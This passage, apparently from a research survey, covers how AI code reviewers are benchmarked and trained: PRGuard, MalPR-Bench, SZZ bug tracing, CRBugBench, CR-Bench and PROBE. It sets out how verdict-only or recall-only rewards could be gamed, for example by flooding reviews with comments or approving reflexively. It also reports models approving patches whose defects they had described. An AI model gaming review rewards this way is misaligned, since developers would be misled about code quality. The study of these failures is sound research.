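As a remedy, the researchers tested a filter that uses the model's proposed fix as evidence. When a model rejects a program and offers a fix, the filter runs both versions on the collection's tests and on extra tests written by GPT-4o. If both versions pass and behave alike, or if only the original passes, the filter changes the verdict to approval. If only the fix passes, it keeps the rejection. If both fail, it relies on the collection's own tests and can have the model judge again, up to twice.

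Averaged over the five models, the filter cut wrong rejections from 69% to 29% on MBPP and from 55% to 16% on HumanEval. No model's rate of wrong approvals rose by more than 2.5 percentage points. But the filter needs tests that distinguish correct code from buggy code, and ordinary pull requests rarely come with them. A reviewer could still use part of this approach and, whenever it judges code to be wrong, give an input on which the code fails.

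### Models that approve wrong patches

Newer models have shown the opposite tendency. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 patches, or sets of edits, that coding agents had written for Django, a Python web framework. The patches had no planted bugs. All had passed a benchmark's usual tests, but the researchers classed 55 as wrong, nearly always because they failed stricter tests. The reviewers could read the repository and run code. Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, whose software runs this kind of AI review on every change.

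Each model reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work it does before answering. The table shows results for the lowest and highest settings.

| Model | Effort | Wrong patches approved | Correct patches rejected | Approval gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | Low | 67% | 6% | 27 points |
| Opus 5.5 | High | 45% | 6% | 49 points |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Low | 65% | 6% | 29 points |
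| Sonnet 5.5 | High | 49% | 9% | 42 points |
| Haiku 5.5 | Low | 78% | 6% | 16 points |
| Haiku 5.5 | High | 51% | 11% | 38 points |

Haiku at low effort comes closest to reflexive approval, since it approved 94% of the correct patches and 78% of the wrong ones. Opus at low effort also produced 18 reviews with no recorded reasoning, all approvals. Of those 18 patches, 12 were correct and 6 were wrong. Only 35 of the 90 patches in the whole set were correct, so Opus wasn't skipping its reasoning at random.

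By the researchers' count, stricter tests reject about one in six of the Django patches that pass the usual tests. At that rate, 83% of patches would be correct without any review, and 91% of the patches Opus approved at high effort would be correct. About two-thirds of Opus's rejections would be right, compared with about 27% for Haiku at medium effort, which rejected 20% of the correct patches.

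The wrong approvals are less serious if the stricter tests check for behaviour that the original problem report didn't require. A Claude model judged that the report clearly required the tested behaviour for only six of the 55 wrong patches, and did not require it for 32. At high effort, Opus approved one of the six and 17 of the 32. Without those 32 patches, too few remained to show that medium effort matched high effort in any of the models, or that high effort beat low at the study's threshold.

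Across all models and settings, the reviewers approved wrong patches 290 times, and in 111 of those reviews their comments described the defect. They were instructed to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that matters, so they may have judged the defect unimportant. In 18 of the 27 rejections of correct patches, the reviewer had found a real defect that the project's official fix also contains, so code used as clean in a test may still have flaws the tester doesn't know about. Language models also classified these reviews, and nobody checked the classifications by hand.

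The two studies differ in too many ways for us to tell why their models err in opposite directions. The Sydney models were older, judged small functions without running them, and in the strictest setting had to propose a fix for any code they rejected. The Claude models had tools and clear limits on what justified a rejection, and they were looking for bugs that one set of tests had already missed. Whether a reviewer is too strict or too lenient seems to depend on the prompt and the code as well as the model.

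### Blocking a change for the wrong reason

A reviewer can also reach the right verdict by accident. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a pull request for an automation platform that let users resume a saved run by sending its identifier. The server checked that the user had access to the project named in the web address, but the existing function it called to fetch the run didn't check that the run belonged to that project. Anyone with a valid identifier could resume a run from somebody else's project and read its stored conversation. CodeRabbit objected to the change, but only because of an unrelated problem with how the browser displayed secrets. A programmer who fixed that problem and merged would have left the access flaw in place.

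To measure how often this happens, the researchers built MalPR-Bench, a set of 89 unsafe pull requests and 50 clean ones. They made 44 of the unsafe changes from published security fixes. Of these, 37 remove a protection, and seven include most of the real fix but leave out one protection. Another 33 come from projects whose first fix was incomplete. The last 12 contain vulnerabilities that the team's reviewer, PRGuard, had discovered in real projects. The clean changes contain complete fixes. Before grading any reviews, the team wrote down which vulnerability a reviewer should name in each unsafe change and which facts in the repository would prove it.

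They tested CodeRabbit on 31 of the unsafe changes and counted any critical or major security finding as a block.

| Type of flaw | Changes | Blocked | Right vulnerability named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe behaviour visible in the code | 17 | 15 | 13 |
| Missing check or other protection | 14 | 9 | 3 |
| Total | 31 | 24 | 16 |

In eight of its 24 blocks, CodeRabbit did not name the vulnerability it was supposed to find. Missing protections caused most of these errors, because the reviewer has no faulty line to point at and has to work out from the rest of the program that a check should be there. CodeRabbit never named the right vulnerability in the seven cases where the proof lay outside the files the pull request changed.

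The size of the gap depends heavily on the choice of cases. On the 12 vulnerabilities that PRGuard had discovered, CodeRabbit blocked ten changes and named the right problem in four. Subtracting these from the totals leaves 14 blocks and 12 correct diagnoses on the other 19 changes. The scoring also gives no credit for finding other security problems, so some of the "wrong" findings may have been real bugs.

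Larger studies have found similar errors. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 265 real changes, nearly all of which had introduced a vulnerability. In 68% of the misses, the model reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but incorrectly explained what could go wrong. A test that checked only the verdict or the location would have counted these as catches. The Claude reviewers in the Django study did better. In their 205 rejections of wrong patches, they named the defect that made the patch wrong 146 times, part of it 23 times and something else 36 times.

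### How PRGuard demands evidence

Chen and colleagues designed PRGuard to keep a model from settling on a theory before it has seen the relevant code. It works in six steps:

1. An ordinary program collects code related to the change, such as the functions that call it and similar functions that apply a security check.
2. A model describes what the change does and marks anything it can't establish as unknown. It doesn't yet propose a vulnerability.
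3. PRGuard compares the description with 21 kinds of security mistake from its development cases and fetches the code needed to check for any that match. It separately lists other places to inspect, so a poor match can't hide them.
4. The model proposes specific vulnerabilities, each with the steps of an attack and any missing evidence.
5. In a separate call, the model checks each link in the attack against particular lines of the repository. If it needs a definition it hasn't seen, it can request it by name.
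6. A fixed rule sets the verdict. PRGuard blocks the change if the evidence supports a complete attack, comments if a link is missing, and otherwise approves. The model then writes up the result but can't alter the verdict.

For the saved run, PRGuard would have to show that the user controls the identifier, that the function fetches runs from any project, and that the repository contains evidence that the function shouldn't do this.

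PRGuard improved the evidence in reviews more than it improved detection. On 19 changes from project histories, GPT-5.5 named the right vulnerability 13 times when it saw only the diff and 14 times inside the full system. Reviews that also gave the required evidence rose from six to 12. With a DeepSeek model, correct diagnoses rose from ten to 12, and those with the required evidence rose from six to ten. The full system differed from the diff-only setup in several ways, so the comparison can't show which step helped. PRGuard wrongly blocked five of the 50 clean changes with GPT-5.5 and four with DeepSeek.

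Chen and colleagues report that PRGuard with DeepSeek named 22 of 31 target vulnerabilities, while CodeRabbit named 16. But all of that lead comes from the 12 vulnerabilities that PRGuard had originally discovered when running GPT-5.5. On the other 19 changes, each system named 12 vulnerabilities. CodeRabbit also blocked 12 of those 19 changes with the right diagnosis and the required evidence, while PRGuard with DeepSeek blocked nine. So the results are weak evidence that PRGuard is the better reviewer.

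Letting a model search freely didn't solve the problem either. The team gave OpenAI's Codex the full repository and three unsafe changes that could be understood only by comparing them with similar code elsewhere. Codex reviewed each change twice. It blocked the change in four of the six reviews but never named the right vulnerability.

### What a reward for the verdict pays for

Some developers train models on the measure that hides this error. *SWE-Critix* (2026) describes a model that judges the work of coding agents. During reinforcement learning, the model receives +1 for answering "yes" when the agent's work passes the tests or "no" when it fails them, and −1 otherwise.

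Suppose a code reviewer trained on such a reward writes four reviews of the change to saved runs. One blocks it because the function doesn't check the project. Another blocks it because of how the browser displays secrets. A third approves it but warns in a comment about the missing check, and the last approves it without comment. The rewards are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The update reinforces the irrelevant objection as much as the correct diagnosis. It also discourages the warning about the missing check, which a careful programmer might have acted on. The 111 Django reviews that described a defect and then approved the patch would lose reward in the same way.

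Clean changes in the training data limit how much reward the reviewer can gain from its objection about secrets. If the data contains equal numbers of clean and unsafe changes, and the reviewer raises the objection equally often on both, the objection gains and loses reward equally often. It earns a net reward only if the reviewer raises it more often on unsafe changes. That could happen if the unsafe changes mostly involve passwords and the clean ones don't, which is another reason to pair each unsafe change with a repaired version of the same code.

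Even when flawed code is paired with a clean version, the reviewer may tell them apart by some difference other than the flaw. A developer can instead reward a review only when it names the known flaw. Planted flaws make this possible because the person or program that plants a flaw can record what it is. The developer then needs a reliable way to decide whether a comment describes the planted flaw, and a separate rule for real bugs that nobody planted.

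### From planted flaws to real ones

Kumar and colleagues report by far the largest difference between scores on planted bugs and scores on real ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 had an F1 score of 0.85 on their 100 mutated pieces of code and 0.07 on 50 real pull requests, and the other four models did even worse on the real ones. All five models found about 70% of the security flaws in the combined set, 13–25% of the logic errors, and almost none of the performance problems.

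These numbers exaggerate the difference. The planted diffs had a median of five lines and the real ones 117, so the models also had much more code to search in the real ones. (The median is higher still, at 189 lines, for the 1,000 real changes in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*) More seriously, the real pull requests were bug fixes, and the team treated the lines each fix changed as the locations of bugs. The team doesn't report reversing the fixes first. If the models were given the repaired code, they may have been right to report nothing.

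The paper also reports that recall fell when the team combined the findings of two models. That is impossible if the combination keeps every finding, so the scoring probably contains an error. The comparison by type of flaw has another problem, because the mutation rules produced many textbook security holes, while the real bug fixes probably involved mostly logic errors. Every item in the test was supposed to contain a bug, so the test couldn't measure false alarms on clean code.

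MalPR-Bench allows a cleaner comparison, though a small one, because the same system reviewed flaws made in different ways. When the diff visibly removed a protection, PRGuard named the vulnerability in all 37 cases with either model. When the diff was a real fix with one protection left out, it named the vulnerability in three of seven cases. Reversing a fix therefore seems to make flaws that are unusually easy to recognise. Yang and colleagues avoided such reversals for this reason, and their eight models found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the vulnerabilities.

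Planted flaws can also be harder to catch than natural ones, as they were for people in the CriticGPT tests. A catch rate on planted flaws depends as much on how the tester chose the flaws as on the reviewer.

This is a particular concern when the tester sells a code reviewer. Qodo built a benchmark by injecting defects into code and reports that its product beats Anthropic's reviewer on it by 12 F1 points. Even an honest company is likely to plant the kinds of defects it had in mind when it designed its product.

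A reviewer tested on public code may also have seen the correct version in training. Shen and colleagues asked Opus to write the official Django fixes from the problem reports alone. For 38 of 67 reports, it reproduced every changed line that the report didn't contain. Remembering a fix didn't help it spot wrong patches. At high effort, it approved 57% of the wrong patches for problems whose fix it fully remembered, and 31% where it remembered only part. It may have approved patches because they resembled the fix it knew, or the problems whose fixes it fully remembered may have been harder to review.

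### Does training cause reflexive approval?

None of these studies shows that training affects a reviewer's approval rates. That would require measuring the rates on flawed and clean changes before and after training, with the same prompt each time. Shen and colleagues tested finished commercial models, so the approvals they recorded could reflect the models' training, the limits in the prompt or the effort setting. In the Sydney study, changing only the instructions lowered GPT-4o's approval rate for correct MBPP solutions from 64% to 12%.

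*ExecuCritic* (2026), which describes how to train a critic alongside a model that writes code, contains a hint that training can make verdicts nearly uniform. The critic learns to predict whether each program passes its tests. When a group of attempts at one task includes both passing and failing programs, an extra term in the training objective compares a passing program's score $s^+$ with a failing one's $s^-$ and adds a penalty of

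$$\max(0,\ m - (s^+ - s^-))$$

The penalty is zero only if the passing program scores higher than the failing one by at least the margin $m$. A critic that gives every program the same score gets a penalty of $m$ each time. According to the paper, this term prevents a nearly constant verdict score in practice. But a constant verdict could be either a rejection or an approval, and the paper's claim is about programs written for set tasks, not pull requests.

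The training experiments that measured what happens to correct code had different results. The models in *PreciseCoder* altered more of it after training, which is closer to reflexive rejection. Xie and colleagues' critic did less damage to correct code and also helped fix more wrong programs, so it became more accurate, not just more lenient. The idea that a reward for verdicts will teach a reviewer to approve everything still rests on arithmetic, since a reviewer that approves everything is usually right in projects where most changes are sound.

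## Tests against bugs that maintainers fixed

Testers can also take known bugs from a project's history, instead of choosing which bugs to hide in the code themselves. A fix by the maintainers, the people who look after the project's code, suggests that the bug was real and that somebody thought it worth fixing. If a tester can work out which earlier change introduced the bug, she can give that change to a reviewer and see whether the review mentions the bug. A developer could use the same information as a training label.

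### Tracing a fix back to its cause

The usual tracing method is called SZZ, after Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, who published it in 2005. It relies on `git blame`, a command that shows which commit last changed each line of a file. SZZ works in three steps:

1. Find a change that fixes a bug, for example by looking for words like "fix" in its title.
2. List the lines that the fix deleted or modified, and run `git blame` on the version of the code just before the fix.
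3. Treat the commits that last touched those lines as the cause, and look up the pull requests they came from.

Suppose nobody had noticed the wrong time unit in the catalogue change, and the programmer merged it in May. In August, a colleague realises that the cache does almost nothing and changes 60 to 60,000. Running `git blame` on the old line leads to the May pull request. The wrong unit is then labelled as a bug that a review of that pull request should have reported.

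Suppose another programmer had renamed the cache from `cache` to `productCache` throughout the project in June, changing the name on that line but not the 60. In August, `git blame` would point to the June pull request because it was the last to change the line. A reviewer who approved the harmless renaming would then lose points for missing a bug, while one who had reported the wrong unit in May would get no credit and might lose points for a false alarm.

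Some versions of SZZ skip refactorings, merges, or changes to whitespace and comments, but this doesn't help when the fix and the cause are in different places. *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies* (Kondo, Kondo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a programmer who renames a function but forgets to update the code that calls it. The fix changes the call, so `git blame` leads to whoever wrote the call, even though it was correct at the time.

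SZZ can't trace the catalogue's renaming bug either. If the fix only adds a line that clears the cached copy, SZZ has no deleted or modified line to trace. If the fix also changed a neighbouring line, SZZ would blame whoever wrote the renaming function, perhaps years earlier.

*AgentSZZ* (Lyu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on the Linux kernel in which 17.47% of bug fixes delete or modify no lines, and another 7.20% fix a bug whose cause is in a different file. `git blame` therefore cannot find the cause of nearly a quarter of the bugs. Reviewers probably need to think about code outside the diff to catch many of the missed bugs, so labels made with SZZ are likely to leave out a disproportionate share of the hard ones.

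Language models may produce better labels. Kondo and colleagues gave Claude Code a project's history up to a bug fix and asked it which commit had caused the bug. They tested it on 79 fixes to Java projects in which the developer had named the cause, and removed that information before the test. Claude Code reached an F1 score of 0.77, while the best of ten existing methods reached 0.70. In about 80% of runs, it read the list of past commits before looking at any individual change.

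Some of Claude Code's apparent mistakes turned out to be errors in the dataset, even though developers had supplied the labels. After the researchers corrected the dataset, the F1 score rose to 0.94. That figure may be too high, because they found the errors by examining Claude Code's failures.

### CRBugBench

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* introduces CRBugBench, a test built by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft. It has 1,000 tasks from 98 open-source projects and 800 from two private codebases at one large company. In half of the open-source tasks, a human reviewer reported the bug before the merge and the author fixed it. In the other half, the bug got through review and someone fixed it later.

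For the second half, the team used SZZ to link 8,846 fixes to earlier pull requests. When SZZ traced a fix to several pull requests, they chose the one with the largest share of the traced lines. They then kept up to 12 links per project, favouring those with the largest shares. Claude Opus 4.8 checked whether the traced lines had introduced the bug, and this removed 432 of 1,168 links, or 37%. SZZ's raw output would therefore make poor training labels, even when most of the traced lines come from one pull request.

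After further filtering, the researchers manually checked 40 bugs drawn from both halves. They judged that 37 were real defects a reviewer could have found with the available context.

The reviewing agent receives the repository, the diff and the pull request's description. It has no internet access and isn't told that the change contains a bug. It writes a list of comments, most severe first. Three models from different companies then vote on whether each comment describes the known bug. On a sample of 40 reviews, their verdicts closely matched the researchers' (an agreement score of 0.89).

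The best agent used Claude Opus 5. The table compares it with Claude Opus 4.6, from five months earlier, on the open-source tasks.

| | Opus 4.6 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs that humans found before merge, in top five comments | 59.1% | 79.6% |
| Bugs that humans found after merge, in top five comments | 36.4% | 64.2% |
| All bugs, in top five comments | 47.7% | 71.9% |
| All bugs, in the first comment | 36.2% | 42.3% |
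| Comments per review | 2.3 | 6.3 |

Opus 5 leads by 24 percentage points when the top five comments are counted, but by only six when only the first is. Much of its advantage therefore comes from writing more comments. The extra comments may still be useful, because a pull request can contain several bugs and Opus 5 may have ranked a different real one first. CRBugBench can't show whether they are, because it measures only recall. A false alarm or nitpick lowers the score only if it pushes the known bug out of the top five. The test also includes no clean changes.

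The team also tried a prompt that asked for more comprehensive reviews. Opus 4.8 went from 2.8 to 4.7 comments per review, and the share of bugs caught by its top five comments rose from 58% to 64%. Opus 5 went from 6.3 to 10 comments, but its top-five share slipped from 71.9% to 71.2%, while its top-ten share rose from 77.3% to 78.7%. A reward that counts only the top five comments might therefore keep models from flooding reviews with nitpicks, since extra comments eventually stop raising the reward.

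CRBugBench also estimates that human reviewers and Opus 5 would together catch 82.1% of the bugs. The team built the test so that people had caught half of the bugs and missed the other half. The estimate adds the 64.2% of missed bugs that Opus 5 caught to the half that people caught. It assumes that people would review just as carefully alongside an AI reviewer. That may not hold, because developers who started from an AI review in the experiment by Tufano and colleagues looked at fewer lines of code.

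### Which bugs the agents missed

The researchers found that agents were more likely to catch severe bugs than less severe ones, despite the worry that AI reviewers report easy, unimportant bugs and miss serious ones. In a statistical model that adjusted for a bug's other features, the odds that an agent would catch it were 1.9 times as high if it was severe. The odds were 2.6 times as high for bugs visible in the diff as for those that required other information. *CR-Bench* also reports higher recall for severe bugs.

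So the need to look beyond the diff seems to make a bug hard to find, while its seriousness doesn't. These results are limited because language models assigned the severity labels, and because the standard prompt told the agents to concentrate on important problems, which probably made them more likely to report the severe ones. The agents also missed many bugs that mattered enough for someone to fix. Even Opus 5's top five comments left out more than a third of the bugs found after merge.

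Agents did worse on large changes and on changes that mixed several kinds of file. Their odds of catching a bug in a pull request were about half as high when it fixed an earlier bug as when it added a new feature. The researchers suggest that the agents focused on checking whether the fix worked. Usability bugs were also hard to catch. The size of the whole project made no measurable difference.

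Performance was up to 25.5% lower on the private codebases than on the open-source projects. Only 23% of the private bugs were visible in the diff, compared with 46% of the open-source bugs, but this difference explained just a fifth of the gap. Private projects may depend more on knowledge that only the company has. The models may also have seen some of the open-source code or the fixes during training, which would make the open-source scores too high.

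When the agents missed a bug, they had usually opened the right file. The six strongest models opened it in 95.6% of runs, commented on it in 80.2%, and described the bug correctly in 56.2%. Agents ran code in only about 8% of their steps and spent most of the rest reading and searching.

The models also sometimes trusted the code's author too much. In a change to Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, a code comment and the pull request's description both described what a condition was supposed to do. The code did something else, but every model accepted it. In a change to Elasticsearch, a search engine, Opus 5 assumed the faulty line was correct and checked the rest of the file against it.

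### Asking a model what it missed

*CR-Bench*, published by researchers at the software company Nutanix in March 2026, tested the effect of prompting a reviewer to find more bugs. The team started from SWE-bench, a collection of GitHub bug reports and their fixes. They ran `git blame` on the lines each fix removed and kept the bug only if all those lines came from a single pull request.

This rule avoids choosing between several possible causes. It also excludes bugs that arise from two changes together, and fixes that only add lines. A language model then decided whether a more careful review might have prevented each bug. The model received the bug report and the fix but not the original pull request, so it couldn't check whether a reviewer would have had enough information. The process left 584 bugs, 174 of which the team checked by hand.

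GPT-5.2 and the smaller GPT-5 mini reviewed the changes in this subset, reading only the diff and the description. In one setup, each model wrote a single review. In the other, based on a method called Reflexion, each model wrote a review and then received a second prompt, which said that the first review had probably missed important bugs and told the model to find them and keep any issue it was unsure about.

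| Model and method | Known bugs found | Comments that match a known bug | Comments judged to be noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one review | 27.0% | 3.6% | 16.4% |
| GPT-5.2, Reflexion | 32.8% | 5.1% | 33.9% |
| GPT-5 mini, one review | 18.4% | 3.5% | 25.7% |
| GPT-5 mini, Reflexion | 27.6% | 3.2% | 52.3% |

Noise here includes some nitpicks as well as false alarms. The percentages imply that with Reflexion, GPT-5.2 found ten more bugs and posted about 160 more noisy comments, while GPT-5 mini found 16 more bugs and posted about 550 more noisy comments. The second prompt may not account for all of these increases, because the initial review instructions also differed between the two setups.

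Reflexion raised GPT-5.2's recall and precision against the known bugs, even though the share of noise doubled. This kind of precision treats a useful suggestion the same as noise if neither matches a known bug. GPT-5.2's other useful suggestions fell from roughly 1,060 to 680, so the known bugs made up a larger share of its comments. A reward based only on recall and precision against known fixes would therefore have scored the noisier reviews higher. The experiment changed prompts rather than training a model, so it doesn't show how far training would exploit this flaw.

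### Real bugs that were not on the list

Audits of whole projects also provide evidence about unmatched comments. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to find bugs anywhere in the code of 20 open-source projects as they stood on 1 January 2025. They compared the agents' findings with 2,457 bugs that were present on that date and that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months.

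An agent auditing a project has no diff to show it where to look, so the recall figures are a poor guide to how well agents review code. But the design has an advantage over tests of code review, because the researchers only needed to know whether a bug was present on the starting date, not which change introduced it.

Agents that audited a whole project in one session found less than 1% of the listed bugs. Dividing each project's files into small groups and giving each group its own session raised the share found about tenfold. The best of ten models still found 20.8% of the listed bugs, and at most 8.1% of any model's findings matched the list.

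Recall rose almost linearly with the number of findings, with a correlation of 0.94. For example, GPT-5.6 Luna at its lowest effort setting reported 2,027 bugs and found 5.3% of the list. GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort reported 8,285 and found 20.8%, both about four times Luna's figures. Precision, the share of findings that matched the list, was 6.5% for Luna and 6.7% for Sol, so Sol's higher recall came from reporting more bugs.

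The correlation isn't perfect, since Muse Spark 1.3, a model from Meta, reported slightly more bugs than Sol but found only 15.9% of the list. The models that reported more had mostly found more real bugs, so the correlation doesn't mean that made-up bugs would raise recall.

Paina and colleagues had a panel of AI agents check 100 findings from each of nine models to find out whether the unmatched findings were real. The agents had to demonstrate each bug with a realistic input. They confirmed 84% of the findings that matched nothing on the list.

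One of the researchers also graded 180 of the checked findings without seeing the panel's verdicts, confirming 103, rejecting 34 and remaining unsure about 43. The panel had confirmed nine of the 34 that the researcher rejected, but had rejected none that the researcher confirmed. The share of real bugs may therefore be somewhat below 84%, but most unmatched findings don't appear to be false alarms.

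The list contains errors; the team rejected 12 of the 100 entries they checked by hand. It is also far from complete, because maintainers will keep fixing old bugs. From the pace of fixes so far, the team estimates that maintainers would fix between 5,200 and 9,400 of the bugs present at the start within five to ten years. An agent that reported exactly those bugs would have a measured precision of only 26–47% against the current list.

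### Do fixes show what matters?

Agents and maintainers also tend to find different kinds of bug. These are some of the largest differences:

| Type of bug | Share of maintainers' fixes | Share of agents' findings |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong arithmetic or comparison | 9.9% | 18.5% |
| Unhandled boundary value, such as zero or an empty list | 9.1% | 13.9% |
| No code for a supported kind of input | 18.0% | 7.7% |
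| Missing entry in a lookup table | 5.1% | 0.7% |
| Wrong type declaration in the public interface | 4.5% | 1.1% |

Agents more often report calculations that are wrong as written, while maintainers more often add something that was missing. CodeRabbit likewise seldom identified a missing security check in tests by Chen and colleagues. A larger share of the maintainers' fixes are for bugs that appear only in a particular environment (10.8%, against 4.7% of the agents' findings) or that can be noticed only by looking at the program's output (3.8% against 0.7%).

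The agents largely miss the same bugs. Another model had an 87% chance of finding a listed bug if all nine runs of GPT-5.6 Luna found it, but only a 5% chance if none did. A reference list that combined several models' findings would therefore still miss many bugs.

Paina and colleagues argue that the list reflects maintainers' priorities. If maintainers only lacked the time to fix everything, the unfixed bugs would be of the same types as the fixed ones. On this view, later fixes are the best available sign of which bugs matter. A fix is stronger evidence than a click on "resolved" because it takes work. An AI panel can judge whether a bug is real, but not whether anyone needs it fixed. At the maintainers' current pace, more than two-thirds of the real bugs that agents report would remain after ten years.

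However, the difference could also come from what people notice. Paina and colleagues suggest that people are more likely to find bugs with visible effects, and acknowledge that maintainers may not know about the bugs they haven't fixed. A user will probably complain if a program rejects a valid file, but years may pass before anyone notices that the last digit of a total is wrong. Even an important bug, such as a security hole, can go unnoticed. To separate what maintainers prioritize from what they know about, researchers could send them a random sample of the agents' confirmed findings and record which ones they fix.

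### Training on later fixes

Cognition and Applied Compute trained SWE-Check on later bug fixes. There is no other known published example, although OpenAI and Cursor have not said exactly what rewards they use. *CR-Bench* mentions reinforcement learning only as future work, and CRBugBench and *PROBE* test existing models. The claims below about rewards are therefore inferred from those tests, not measured in training.

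A reward that only counts matches with known fixes would favor reporting more bugs, as would any reward for recall alone. In the *PROBE* audits, reporting four times as many bugs produced four times as many matches.

A penalty for unmatched findings would discourage this, but it would mostly penalize reports of real bugs. If seven of 100 findings match the list and 84% of the other 93 are real, the penalty falls on 78 real bugs and 15 false alarms. If a match earns one point, any penalty above about 0.075 points makes the average finding lower the reward. The model would then earn the most by reporting only the kinds of bug that maintainers tend to fix. That would be useful if fixes reflect priorities, but harmful if they mainly reflect what users happened to notice.

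The proportions may differ for reviews of single changes, where there is less code to search. However, *CR-Bench* reports a similar pattern. Only 3.6% of GPT-5.2's comments in its single reviews matched a known bug, but the judge rated most of the others valid.

A developer could instead penalise only findings that a checker shows to be false. This would be expensive with a panel like the one in *PROBE*, which cost $0.86 per finding. If a model wrote eight reviews of each of 10,000 changes, with five comments per review, checking every comment would cost about $344,000. A single judge would cost less but make more mistakes. The reward would still need a small penalty per comment to discourage the model from flooding reviews with nitpicks.

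None of these rewards can give credit for a bug that the tracing method misses. Suppose a company trained a reviewer on the catalogue change with SWE-Check's reward, using labels from SZZ. The programmer has already corrected the wrong time unit that the reviewer reported, but the renaming bug remains. SZZ can't trace that bug, so the change would count as clean. The reviewer would earn the full 1.5 points for reporting nothing and zero for correctly warning about stale product names.
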